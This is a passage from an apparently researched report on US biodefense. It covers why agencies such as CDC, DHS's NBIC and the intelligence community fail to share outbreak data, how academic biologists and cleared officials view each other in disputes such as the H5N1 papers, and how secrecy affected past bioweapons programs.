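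ODNI could share a scientific question, which is whether a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative. In an October 2023 memo quoted by Hart, an intelligence official told the Director of National Intelligence that proof of this would be "a significant factor" supporting a laboratory origin. Scientists on either side of the origin debate could agree that such proof would matter. The same memo listed "no specific action planned" for the first two gaps in the agencies' knowledge. The January 2025 memo mentioned plans for an independent panel of outside experts, but U.S. Right to Know found no indication of whether the agencies ever created it.

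In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released more records under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The title treats a laboratory origin as established. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) noted that the intelligence agencies still had no definitive conclusion about the virus's origin and that nobody had independently verified the documents. Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, has repeatedly denied misleading Congress or covering up the origin.

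ODNI still withholds much of the evidence. In a letter accompanying the January 2025 memo, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies that had removed classified information. Most said they were protecting intelligence activities, sources and methods, while the Energy Department cited a category for military plans and weapons. A retired CIA officer who helped review the records disputes ODNI's claim that it cannot release more. He told Kamb (2026) that the reports he saw were still readable after redaction.

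## Why do US biodefense agencies fail to share information with each other?

In a suspicious outbreak, one federal agency may hold the patients' test results, another the reports of dead livestock, and a third the intelligence that someone was planning an attack. Information often moves up through one agency without reaching others that need it, which officials call stovepiping. In 2007 Congress created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to bring the government's disease data together. Most of its partner agencies have not given it their raw data. When auditors asked why, officials mostly cited privacy law, contracts, staffing and distrust. Classification seems to have mattered less, at least for ordinary disease data.

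### Who holds what

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 19 of NBIC's partner agencies and found that 11 collected or analysed disease data as a major part of their work (GAO, 2015). Five more had data that might help, such as weather records that could show where an outbreak would spread. The other three mainly used information the others produced. The table lists the most important holders of information in an outbreak, with typical barriers to sharing it.

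| Holder | Information | Typical barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Disease reports from states, cities and tribes | Agreements with those governments; privacy law |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Contamination of food and drugs | Companies' confidential information |
| Department of Agriculture | Diseases of livestock and crops | Private ownership of records; risk to trade |
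| Department of Veterans Affairs | Records of its patients | Medical privacy law |
| Intelligence agencies | Reports on foreign groups and programs | Clearances and compartments |
| DHS | Air samples; flight and cargo data | Limits on sensitive unclassified information |
| FBI | Criminal evidence and interviews | Protection of the investigation |
| Defense and Energy laboratories | Test results | Classification of some projects |

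### One outbreak, seen from several agencies

Suppose nine workers at a small-town feed mill develop severe pneumonia in the same week, and cattle die on nearby farms. The hospital tells the state health department, which tells the CDC. The CDC's agreement with the state bars it from passing the raw records to another agency. It may share totals after removing anything that could identify a patient, but in a small town an age and an employer may be enough to identify someone. CDC officials told GAO that removing such details can take so long that the data are no longer useful.

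A vet reports the dead cattle to the Department of Agriculture. Officials there hesitate to circulate an unconfirmed finding because foreign buyers might stop importing American beef. During the bird flu outbreak that began in December 2014, 52 countries and the European Union restricted imports of American poultry. Meanwhile, the FDA finds something wrong with one of the mill's ingredients but can't tell other agencies about the supplier's process because it is confidential commercial information.

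Suppose a CDC epidemiologist is investigating an outbreak, and an informant overseas has reported that a group discussed poisoning animal feed. An intelligence agency holds his report in a compartment, which only people on an access list can read. The epidemiologist has no clearance, and her supervisor has one but is not on the list. One colleague is on the list, but he has to read the report in a secure room and can't tell her why he is suddenly interested in feed.

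The FBI then opens a case. Its agents take the remaining feed as evidence and share the test results with only a small group, so that a suspect at the mill won't hear about them. DHS has no air samplers in the town.

An analyst at NBIC first learns of the outbreak from a local newspaper's website. She raises it on the center's daily conference call, where the CDC and the Department of Agriculture each describe what they can. The call may be enough to connect the sick workers with the dead cattle, without anyone having to hand over a database. But nobody mentions the informant's report, the only classified item in the story, so the others don't learn that they might be dealing with an attack.

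### The anthrax letters and BioWatch

Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001. The FBI treated the letters as evidence in a murder case, the CDC had to find and treat people exposed to the spores, and the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick examined the powder. Each needed to know what the others had found, but a rule that protects evidence for a trial can delay a warning to doctors. According to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2009), the attacks also exposed longstanding weaknesses in the public health system. Better information sharing among the three agencies would not have fixed those weaknesses.

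The BioWatch air samplers have been running since 2003. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports that they operate in 32 metropolitan areas and are the only civilian system in the country that can give early warning of a biological attack. The warning is useful only if federal and local officials know who will tell whom and what each will do next, which they learn mainly by practising together. But DHS's inspector general found that BioWatch no longer held routine large-scale exercises, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program*. The inspector general also criticized the network's limited coverage and the small range of threats it could detect.

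Some of the information officials would want about BioWatch did not exist, so changing the classification rules would not have helped them get it. Defense Daily's *DHS Mulls BioWatch Upgrade But GAO Says Data Lacking On Detection Capabilities* reported that DHS had no reliable information about how well the existing equipment could detect an attack. Auditors also found that BioWatch did not monitor all the agents it was designed to detect, and senators raised this with DHS officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Revamps Health Office as Lawmakers Plan Broader Overhaul*.

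### What NBIC received from its partners

The 2007 law requires NBIC's member agencies to use their "best efforts" to supply information, connect their data systems to the center's, and send it staff, but it does not name any agency that must join.

Two years later, NBIC was receiving finished reports from five of its 11 partners and no raw data from any. GAO explained that an agency writes a finished report after it has identified an outbreak and its leaders have approved the wording. But NBIC was looking for the earliest signs, such as symptoms patients describe in emergency rooms, which might reveal an outbreak before laboratory tests could. Only one partner had completed the agreement needed to send such data. That partner had promised data from a single source on food safety and had not yet sent any.

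NBIC's ten contract analysts worked mostly from news reports. More than 98 percent of the center's data came from open sources outside the federal government, including a service that searched 13,000 foreign media outlets. NBIC also demonstrated a tool that plotted outbreaks on a map. ASIS International's *Biosurveillance Stays Stovepiped* (2010) quotes Jennifer Nuzzo, a pandemic specialist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, who said the tool was helpful, "but the larger issue is where it gets its data."

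By 2015, five of the 19 agencies that GAO surveyed were sharing some raw data. Eight of the 11 agencies with major disease-tracking duties said NBIC helped them little or not at all in spotting outbreaks, often because its reports repeated information they had already published. Agencies with smaller roles liked the reports better because they had no staff to follow every field.

Without its partners' data, NBIC could not tell them much that was new, so they saw little reason to send data. In 2009, officials from seven of the 14 offices that GAO interviewed said they did not really understand why NBIC wanted their data. Five offices cited doubts about the center's value as a reason for not lending it staff.

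The 2015 survey also found that these agencies do share some information. Ten of the 11 main disease-tracking agencies combined information from outside their own fields, and the Environmental Protection Agency got useful information directly from seven other bodies. These direct exchanges work well when officials know whom to ask, but they are less likely to reveal an attack that appears as a minor oddity in each of several databases, which is the kind of pattern Congress wanted NBIC to find.

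GAO's *National Biosurveillance Integration Center Has Taken Steps to Address Challenges* (2023) reported that NBIC could now search a Veterans Affairs database that left out patient-level information, an Interior Department system on sick and dead wildlife, and DHS's own records of flights and cargo. NBIC had also bought access to ambulance records from a private company. But the CDC still could not share the data it collected from states, because it had negotiated each agreement separately and its officials considered it impractical to reopen them all.

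Officials at 11 of 12 agencies told GAO that they used NBIC's reports, and several had found them especially helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic. These views were more favorable than those in 2015, but GAO chose agencies that already worked with NBIC or knew its reports. Between 2019 and 2022, recipients opened an average of only about 16 to 21 percent of the center's emails each year, although the layout let most of them see a summary without opening the attachment.

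### How much of this is secrecy?

The officials GAO interviewed in 2015 gave many reasons for withholding data, but classification was not among the main ones. Some feared that a leak would damage farm exports or alarm the public. Others did not want health data to reach DHS, because DHS also has law enforcement duties and might pass the data on without the right context. The FDA, the CDC and Veterans Affairs cited legal limits on sharing.

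Some of the data did not exist in a usable form, so even willing agencies could not share it. Water utilities reported violations of drinking water standards only every three months. Private companies held many of the health records for livestock, and knowledge of disease in wild animals had large gaps.

Since 2006, the law has required the Department of Health and Human Services to build a nationwide network that tracks public health in near real time. GAO noted that auditors in 2022 found the department had made minimal progress, partly because it had not set the technical standards that states needed to exchange data. Neither classified information nor a rival agency explains the delay, because the network was for ordinary health data and belonged to one department.

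Staff shortages and reorganization badly weakened NBIC itself. After DHS moved the center into its new Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in December 2017, NBIC lost both federal employees on its outreach team. It stopped surveying its partners and dropped the two interagency committees that oversaw its work, which did not meet again until 2021. The office issued a five-year plan for the center in 2019 but did not finish the first annual plan for carrying it out until March 2023, six months before the five years ended. By then NBIC had a budget of about $16 million a year, six federal employees and about 30 contractors. Only three agencies had staff posted there, and one health office said it could not spare anyone.

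It is harder to show that rivalry was a cause. Twelve of the 14 offices interviewed in 2009 were unsure what NBIC was for or whether taking part was worthwhile. Several said that in an emergency they would go to DHS's National Operations Center instead. These answers could reflect either rivalry or honest doubt about a new office. Some also feared that NBIC would misread their data and spread a false alarm, a concern that came up repeatedly in a practice exercise.

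These audits are much weaker evidence about the sharing of secret intelligence. The 2015 survey included the National Center for Medical Intelligence, a Pentagon office that studies foreign health threats, but left out the Office of the Director of National Intelligence because NBIC had no direct relationship with it and dealt with the intelligence agencies through DHS's own intelligence office. Interviews with health officials will also tend to understate the effect of compartments, because officials can't complain about being refused reports they don't know exist.

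Secrecy seems to have added to the difficulty. In 2009 NBIC wanted $90 million for a broader information-sharing system secure enough to hold classified data. Medical intelligence analysts already exchanged information with the CDC, the Department of Agriculture and DHS through an encrypted website called Wildfire. But auditors later found that the National Center for Medical Intelligence lacked formal roles and responsibilities for distributing its intelligence, the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported. Without someone assigned to send a report, even an official with clearance and a good reason to see it may not receive it.

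Secrecy seems to be a smaller obstacle to sharing everyday disease data than law, money and mistrust. Nobody has published comparable evidence on how often intelligence about biological threats fails to reach the health officials who could use it.

### The case for keeping information apart

Some of these barriers help keep information coming in. States give the CDC their data on agreed terms, and patients expect what they tell doctors to stay private. If the records went straight to the Department of Homeland Security, which also polices the border, some patients might avoid clinics and some states might send less data. The Veterans Affairs arrangement is a reasonable compromise, because NBIC's analysts can look for unusual patterns without seeing anyone's medical file. But the partnership began in 2015, and analysts didn't get access until June 2017.

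Sharing information also creates more places from which it can leak. In 2023 NBIC's daily list of outbreaks went to about 1,500 federal email addresses and 650 belonging to state and local bodies. It also went to Congress, companies and four allied countries. The center left sensitive details out of the versions sent outside the federal government. That works for a summary, but it would not be safe to send information that could identify an informant to 1,500 addresses.

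Wider access also increases the risk from insiders. The FBI, which had been sharing evidence with the Army's biodefense laboratory, concluded that a scientist there had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a later National Academies review found that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from.

Finally, analysts who work separately can catch each other's mistakes. The agencies that disagree about the origin of COVID-19 have at least shown policymakers that the evidence is open to more than one reading. This is a good reason to let agencies reach their own conclusions, but a less convincing one for denying them evidence, as the withheld doubts about Curveball showed.

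In a 2015 report also titled *Biosurveillance*, GAO offered Congress several options. They ranged from giving NBIC more authority to obtain data, which might also require more money, to repealing the center's statute or giving up on national integration.

### National strategies and the 2026 reorganization

The White House has tried to coordinate the agencies through written strategies. Its 2012 biosurveillance strategy called for combining health data with intelligence and law enforcement information but gave NBIC no specific role. In October 2017 auditors found that the government had no way to use what it knew about threats to set biodefense budgets across all agencies. GAO thought the strategy then in preparation might provide one, according to the trade publication HSToday. The White House issued that strategy in 2018 and replaced it in October 2022. The 2022 strategy describes biosurveillance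 as including communicating essential information about human, animal and plant disease. A year later, the CDC's agreements with the states still prevented it from sharing their data with NBIC.

GAO also reported that agencies had no process for jointly setting priorities for biodefense exercises or tracking what went wrong in them. Agencies could therefore run into the same obstacle repeatedly without anyone being responsible for removing it.

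Congress used the 2026 DHS spending act to close the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and distribute its work, money and staff around DHS, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026). A civil service coordinator replaces the office's assistant secretary, and Coyle expects work on these weapons to lose influence as a result. He thinks some of the moves make sense, such as giving border officers control of the radiation detectors they use. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) lost its outreach staff because of its previous move, which was into the office that has now closed.

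The administration's 2027 budget instead proposed a separate office for weapons of mass destruction inside DHS's cybersecurity agency, with continued money for BioWatch, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association. *New Trump Administration Budget Cuts $707M from CISA Funding* (Alger, 2026) lists a $40 million cut for the reorganization. Coordination at the White House may have weakened too. HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026) said that officials had paused the work of the White House pandemic preparedness office the previous June.

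Julie Brewer, a leader of DHS's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, promised "large investments" in biosurveillance in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). The money would go toward integrating data the government already has and detecting biological agents in high-risk places. The directorate is considering new test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It can build those if it has the money and the cities agree, but to integrate existing data it will need the consent of the agencies, states and companies that own the data.

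## How do these habits look to academic biologists, and how do academics look to cleared officials?

Academic biologists and intelligence analysts mostly did not meet, unlike officials at federal health and security agencies, who do meet but often withhold information from each other. James Petro, then a graduate student at the Joint Military Intelligence College, called the relationship between biologists and analysts "nearly nonexistent" in *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*, a 2004 article in the CIA's journal. Evidence of how each group saw the other comes mainly from prominent people who testified or attended workshops, and their views did not divide neatly by profession.

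Nuclear physicists had a longer history with secrecy than biologists did. American weapons designers needed a special clearance, and the National Academies described them as, in effect, "a closed society". Petro explained that the government took control of fission research while the field was young and few people had the expertise. Biology had tens of thousands of researchers in many countries. Apart from the old weapons program and a handful of Pentagon projects, most of their work over the previous 50 years had no security controls, so biologists without clearances had little reason to meet people who held them.

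### What biologists objected to

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government moved to tighten controls. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the White House chief of staff told agencies in March 2002 to check whether they were inappropriately disclosing information about weapons of mass destruction. The same month, the Pentagon drafted a rule that would have extended controls to basic and applied research. According to Petro, the rule would have given Pentagon managers more say over whether laboratories they funded could publish some of their findings. Scientists attacked the draft, and the Pentagon dropped it.

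The government went ahead with new rules that required laboratories to register and anyone who handled one of about three dozen dangerous agents to undergo a background check. Even scientists doing defensive research ran into obstacles. Nancy Connell, who directed a biodefense center at a New Jersey medical university, had $3 million from the Department of Defense to study how people respond to anthrax infection, but she waited nearly three years for the strain she needed. "It was a really long wait and a frustrating wait," she told Dana Wilkie, in *Today's World*.

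Ron Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology, and other scientists told a House committee that the government should define a threat before it screened foreign graduate students. Scientists also disliked the "sensitive but unclassified" label because nobody could tell in advance what it would cover. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected classified research as unsuitable for its campus laboratories. Students need to publish to get jobs, and many laboratories depend on students and colleagues from abroad, so a professor could lose staff because of a vague rule even if no official ever enforced it.

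Biologists accepted some secrecy. In 2002 the National Academies removed a chapter from a study of agricultural terrorism after its authors and the Department of Agriculture agreed that the chapter could help an attacker. Atlas warned against publishing anything that could serve as "a cookbook for bioterrorism", according to a Reuters report in Dawn on a January 2003 conference in Washington. But he thought scientists should decide for themselves what was ethical to publish rather than rely on the government.

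### What worried security officials

Some members of Congress thought scientists had already shown poor judgment. In 2002 researchers described in *Science* how they had made poliovirus from artificial DNA. Representative Dave Weldon and seven colleagues introduced a resolution that criticized the journal's publisher for printing "a blueprint" for terrorists. Parney Albright, of the White House Office of Homeland Security, promised that unclassified research would stay unrestricted, in line with Reagan's 1985 directive. But he advised scientists to set up their own review process before the public demanded that the government do it.

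Petro worried instead that biologists judged risk by the standards of honest colleagues. In 1975 leading researchers had met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. Petro thought they had assumed that scientists' integrity would prevent misuse. Integrity would not stop someone who wanted a weapon, he wrote, and the Soviet program had worked hard to improve its germs with genetic engineering. A biologist reading only the open literature would have had trouble learning of this work.

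Some evidence of hostile intentions is public. Senator Joseph Lieberman opened *Biological Security* (2012), a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, by recalling a recent speech by Secretary of State Hillary Clinton. She had warned that Al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was calling for recruits with degrees in microbiology or chemistry. The appeal showed that the group wanted people with this training, but not whether anyone capable had responded.

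Other people with security backgrounds took the biologists' side. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, told the January 2003 conference that the security community wanted "blanket restrictions on all scientists", and that these would do little for security and seriously harm science. Petro agreed that general restrictions could be "disastrous". He compared biology to a spider's web, in which cutting one strand weakens distant parts, including the research behind new vaccines. But the academic bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought it was "nuts" to put dangerous information on websites.

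Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* also describes a survey that asked 59 experts who was most likely to attack, whether intelligence agencies could see an attack coming and whether particular biodefense experiments were appropriate. Their opinions varied widely. Officials and biologists can therefore hold opposite views of a risk without either side being careless.

### The CIA's meeting with microbiologists

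On January 23 and 24, 2003, the CIA's Strategic Assessments Group met leading microbiologists in Washington to discuss bioterrorism and scientific openness. The National Research Council, which carries out the National Academies' studies, hosted the meeting. The organizers kept it unclassified so that scientists with no clearance and little or no contact with security agencies could take part.

Afterwards Kerry Brenner of the National Research Council emailed the participants a message that the CIA would be "assembling a short, classified summary" of the meeting. Peg Brickley reported in *CIA openness report to be classified?* that the scientists responded with many questions. The CIA may have had an ordinary reason for the plan, since a summary that mixed the scientists' remarks with secret intelligence would have to carry the intelligence's classification. But the CIA had invited the scientists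 to talk about openness, and the plan would have prevented those without clearances from reading or correcting an account of their own remarks.

Brickley reported that the CIA may have reversed its position. In November 2003 the agency produced a two-page unclassified report, which Secrecy News (2003), a newsletter on government secrecy, obtained and described in *CIA Looks at the Future of Bioweapons*. The CIA's online record also lists the report's original classification as "U", for unclassified. It is unclear whether the scientists' protest changed the agency's mind, or whether the CIA kept a separate classified version.

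In *The Darker Bioweapons Future* (2003), the CIA wrote that most panelists thought American life scientists were more or less "over" their "Vietnam-era distrust" of the national security establishment and would be open to working with it. This is the agency's own summary of what unnamed scientists told it. Those scientists had agreed to attend, so they were probably friendlier to the agency than most, and they spoke before learning of the plan to classify the summary.

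One panelist suggested that biologists could act as "a living sensor web" at international conferences, in university laboratories and through informal networks, alerting the government to discoveries with weapons potential. Petro hoped that closer contact would bring reports of foreign researchers who made suspicious requests for information or materials. The panelists expected traditional intelligence methods to work poorly against advanced biological weapons, so such reports could be valuable. But foreign scientists might talk less freely if they thought their American colleagues were reporting on them. The CIA noted that the workshop had not discussed the legal implications.

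### Would restricting information help?

In 2006 a National Research Council committee firmly supported openness. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information* quotes its conclusion that limits on the flow of information were, in general, unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse. The committee thought such limits would make it harder for society to protect itself and were "likely to weaken national and human security". Its first recommendation was to promote the free exchange of life sciences information "to the maximum extent possible".

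The committee took the threat seriously. In its concluding chapter, published by the National Academies, it expected the range of likely agents to widen as advanced biology spread around the world. That spread supports its case against secrecy, because one country can do little to hide knowledge that laboratories in dozens of others can produce.

Mitchel Wallerstein, a former Pentagon official, had already argued the security side at the January 2003 conference. He considered some restrictions necessary, but wanted them to cover far fewer subjects than they had during the Cold War. He argued that a "modest delay" to review a sensitive paper would do little harm, that universities should be more careful about whom they admitted to research, and that the government should examine visa applicants more closely.

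The reply is strongest for the rare paper that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because a journal can publish a delayed paper later but cannot take back a published one. The committee's qualification "in general" leaves room for such exceptions. The reply is a much weaker argument for routine review, which would slow thousands of harmless papers to catch a few. Nobody can properly test either position, because nobody can count the attacks that secrecy prevented or the treatments it delayed.

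### How analysts read a published experiment

The argument over publication depends partly on how much a reader can do with a paper. Kathleen Vogel, a biological chemist turned scholar of science and technology (not the Vogel who wrote the history of Detrick), has studied how intelligence analysts judge this. She interviewed analysts and policymakers about cases including Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories and the artificial poliovirus.

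In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Kathleen Vogel argued that American assessments concentrate on things that are easy to list, such as published papers, genetic data, equipment and supplies. These are all getting cheaper and more widely available, so the threat appears to rise steeply. She thought analysts paid too little attention to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and often cannot write down.

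Her example was the same poliovirus experiment that had alarmed Weldon. By her account, people without the original team's practical skill had tried to repeat it with the written instructions and free access to the materials, and had failed. If she was right, "blueprint" was an exaggeration. In another case, ten researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, with help from three companies, took several years to build the genome of a small bacterium.

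Analysts and academics debated the point at a workshop in London in September 2012, which Vogel helped organize. Gerald Epstein, by then a DHS official, presented the view that biotechnology is steadily becoming more powerful and easier to obtain. The sociologist Paul Martin responded with case studies in which new biotechnologies had typically taken 35 years to become useful.

Martin's cases concerned commercial products, which must be reliable, safe and profitable, while a terrorist may need something to work only once. A government can hire people with the right skills, as the Soviet Union did. Vogel's examples, now more than a decade old, are good evidence that a paper alone was not enough in those cases, but they can't show how long that will remain true.

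Her argument also gives universities reason for concern. If skill matters more than text, withholding papers provides little protection, but training the wrong person becomes a bigger risk. That makes Wallerstein's proposals on admissions and visas relevant again, and those proposals affect the students and foreign colleagues whom biologists most want to protect.

### A secret briefing on bird flu

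In 2011 two teams prepared papers showing how they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, so the Department of Health and Human Services consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts including scientists, lawyers and journal editors. That December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

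The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised papers. Officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center gave it a classified briefing on the risk of misuse and the political effects abroad. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, told the Senate committee in April that many members came away with the impression that publishing in full would not raise the risk much, and that withholding the details would probably damage fragile international agreements on influenza.

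The briefing was classified Secret, but the briefers said their supporting evidence was classified higher. Most of the members were academic scientists. They could not examine the data or the assumptions, and Keim said they "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". The board then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

Biologists usually complain about secret evidence when officials use it to justify restrictions, as many virologists did over the Energy Department's judgment on COVID-19. Here the officials used it to argue for publication, and the scientists still had no way to check it. Keim thought the briefing greatly influenced the members, but the researchers had also revised their papers and answered questions in person, and the government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research. It is therefore impossible to say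 how many votes the briefing changed.

Sabrina Richards reported in *Flu Review Criticized* that one board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, attacked the review in an April 12 letter to the National Institutes of Health. He complained that the board had been looking for a way "to get out of this difficult situation", and criticized the intelligence briefing. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both teams, disagreed about the briefing, telling the senators that he had a great deal of trust in the Director of National Intelligence "to tell us what we need to know". Keim found Osterholm's criticism hard to evaluate. He suspected that any advisory board would at some point have to accept a secret summary at face value.

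The intelligence agencies also complained about access. In a policy brief for International Security, *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, Kathleen Vogel reported that during the controversy the main analytic units responsible for biological threats had neither the manuscripts nor access to the board's discussions. An intelligence representative had sat with the board as a non-voting member when it first met in 2005, according to the transcript published by NSABB (2005), but the analysts who needed the papers evidently still did not get them. The agencies joined the debate only after the board's first recommendation. Vogel does not say in the brief whether the officials who spoke to the board in March had read the papers by then.

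Analysts also doubted the board's independence, since critics accused it of conflicts of interest. Keim conceded that the main witnesses at the March meeting were biased, because they were the authors and a colleague who wanted the work published, but he thought experienced scientists could allow for that.

Vogel criticized the board for studying the written methods and questioning the two lead scientists without visiting the laboratories or interviewing at length the people who had done the work. She found the same fault in intelligence assessments. *Restricted Science*, a 2014 article, made the same criticism of the board and said the fear that the papers would allow hostile groups to repeat the experiments was exaggerated. But Thomas Inglesby, who ran the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, opposed publishing Fouchier's revised paper because nobody could accurately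 predict whether a hostile scientist, group or state would repeat the work, and an outbreak could put millions of lives at risk.

### Full methods for those who need them

The board's first recommendation left open what to do about researchers and health officials with a good reason to see the missing details. One proposal was to publish shortened papers and give the full methods only to people with a need to know. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired Arizona judge, wrote that the board had tried hard to find a balance between openness and security when it discussed who should receive the results, but had not found one.

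The first difficulty was deciding who needed the details. Fauci thought knowing the mutations could be critical for tracking influenza around the world, which would mean sending them to laboratories in many countries. Inglesby replied that surveillance systems analysed very few virus sequences in real time, and that officials would cull infected birds whatever the mutations were. If Fauci was right, too many people would have needed the details for the methods to stay secret for long. On Inglesby's view, the details could have gone to only a few people, but there would also have been less reason to do the research.

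The government enforces need-to-know internally through signed agreements and penalties, but a virologist in Jakarta or Rotterdam would have been subject to neither. Ehrlich listed two questions still unresolved in 2014: who should make such decisions and how anyone would enforce them.

The United States could not settle the matter alone, either. The Dutch government invoked European export-control law over the results before the March meeting. MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues* reported that in February a panel convened by the World Health Organization had declined to support publishing the papers in shortened form. The National Academies' *Official Statements* lists a December 2011 statement in which the organization expressed concern that the research could undermine its new framework for pandemic preparedness. Countries that supplied virus samples under that framework could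 reasonably have objected if the US government decided which of their scientists might see the results.

Secrecy also harmed the review itself. Board members had promised confidentiality, so they could not correct inaccurate leaks and press reports. Ehrlich thought this had damaged the board's credibility. She proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission whose members would have access to security information and could call on outside experts.

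Scientists have found it easier to withhold details when they made the decision themselves. In October 2013, researchers in California announced a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism but withheld its genetic sequence because no antidote existed for its toxin. They and public health officials agreed to withhold it before publication.

### People who work in both worlds

Some biologists hold clearances and advise the agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency set up a scientific advisory group called BioChem 20/20 in 1998. In November 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence created the Biological Sciences Experts Group, partly because the commission that investigated the Iraq failure had recommended better access to outside scientists. Its members come from universities, companies and non-profit groups. They can help design experiments, review the agencies' scientific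 programs and advise on how to collect and interpret intelligence about biological threats.

Vogel acknowledged that the group had made it easier for analysts to find a specialist, but complained that it seemed to include only technical experts and nobody who studied how laboratories learn and fail. Petro, by contrast, had written that intelligence officers who did not understand the underlying biology would do little good on an advisory board, and that the agencies had long struggled to keep biologists on staff. He also wanted the agencies to share at least their unclassified information about dangerous agents with researchers working on new treatments.

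Since 2008, analysts in every agency have been under a directive to seek out experts outside the government. One analyst called it "pretty much an unfunded mandate" in an interview quoted in Vogel and Knight's *Analytic Outreach for Intelligence* (2014). The analyst said few offices followed it because they had little money, had to justify their choice of academic and ran into problems with security clearances. Individual partnerships have continued. Vogel wrote a 2025 book on American intelligence failures with Carl Ford, who led the State Department's intelligence bureau before the invasion of Iraq, according to a publication list at Arizona State University.

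## Does compartmentalization improve or damage the work done inside it?

Compartments keep the results of secret biology projects from enemies who might misuse them, but also from colleagues who might correct them or build on them. Secrecy has sometimes hindered an enemy, but their own secrecy also seems to have slowed several covert weapons programs. It is much less certain that secrecy damages the work of a lawful defensive laboratory.

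The historian Peter Galison's *Removing Knowledge* (2004) describes a case in which secrecy apparently worked. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear scientists agreed to stop publishing on fission. German scientists then spent the war trying to slow neutrons with heavy water, although graphite would have worked far better. They might have overlooked graphite even without the agreement, but it probably did little harm to Allied research, because scientists could still talk to each other about their work.

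Secrecy has also kept people on the same side from sharing what they knew. Department of Agriculture researchers, for example, unknowingly repeated Detrick's work on plant-killing chemicals. Astronomers had a similar experience. Satellites built to detect secret Soviet nuclear tests led to the discovery of gamma-ray bursts, now a major subject in astrophysics. Radio astronomers learned that intelligence agencies had long known important facts about their best instruments.

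### Skill that instructions leave out

Compartments can also block the spread of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Kathleen Vogel thought intelligence analysts neglected. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the George Mason University biodefense specialist explained that an experienced biologist can tell by looking whether cells are doing well, but may struggle to describe what she sees. Small differences in humidity or handling can ruin an experiment even when the person running it has correct notes from someone else.

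People often do not realize they have this knowledge. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, they first said it would be easy. She then asked them to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage they thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and they ended up much less sure.

She also asked how long the learning took. The Soviet Union staffed Vector, a laboratory founded in the 1970s, with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. Veterans of the American program, which had started without such teachers, said they needed about two decades. These figures are recollections, not measurements, but they come from people who did the work in two rival countries.

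Need-to-know suits this kind of learning poorly because someone has to decide in advance what information a task requires, and the expert and the learner may both be unable to say. A small compartment also limits how many people learn a skill. In the early 2000s, the US government had trouble making a foam for Trident missile warheads because many of the specialists had retired. Retirements can cause the same problem in an open laboratory, but more people there have had the chance to learn.

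### Five weapons programs compared

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that producing a biological weapon depends not only on materials and expertise but also on how a program organizes and manages its scientists. She said a covert program is at a disadvantage because it must restrict the spread of knowledge. She expanded the argument in a 2014 book with the same main title, based on more than a decade of research and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and she replied.

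The table sets out her five cases. She counts a weapon as working only if it could cause mass casualties rather than local contamination.

| Program | Secrecy | Other problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Secret, but acknowledged from 1946 | Poor coordination, repeated reorganization, low priority | Working weapons that did not satisfy the military |
| Soviet Union | Covert, and in breach of a treaty from the 1970s | Political interference, rigid planning, scattered sites | Working weapons, but fewer advances than the spending suggested |
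| Iraq | Covert | Party loyalists replaced experts; fear of violence | Filled munitions, but no working weapon by her definition |
| South Africa | Covert | The director diverted resources for personal gain | No working weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Covert | Little expertise; no state support | No working weapon |

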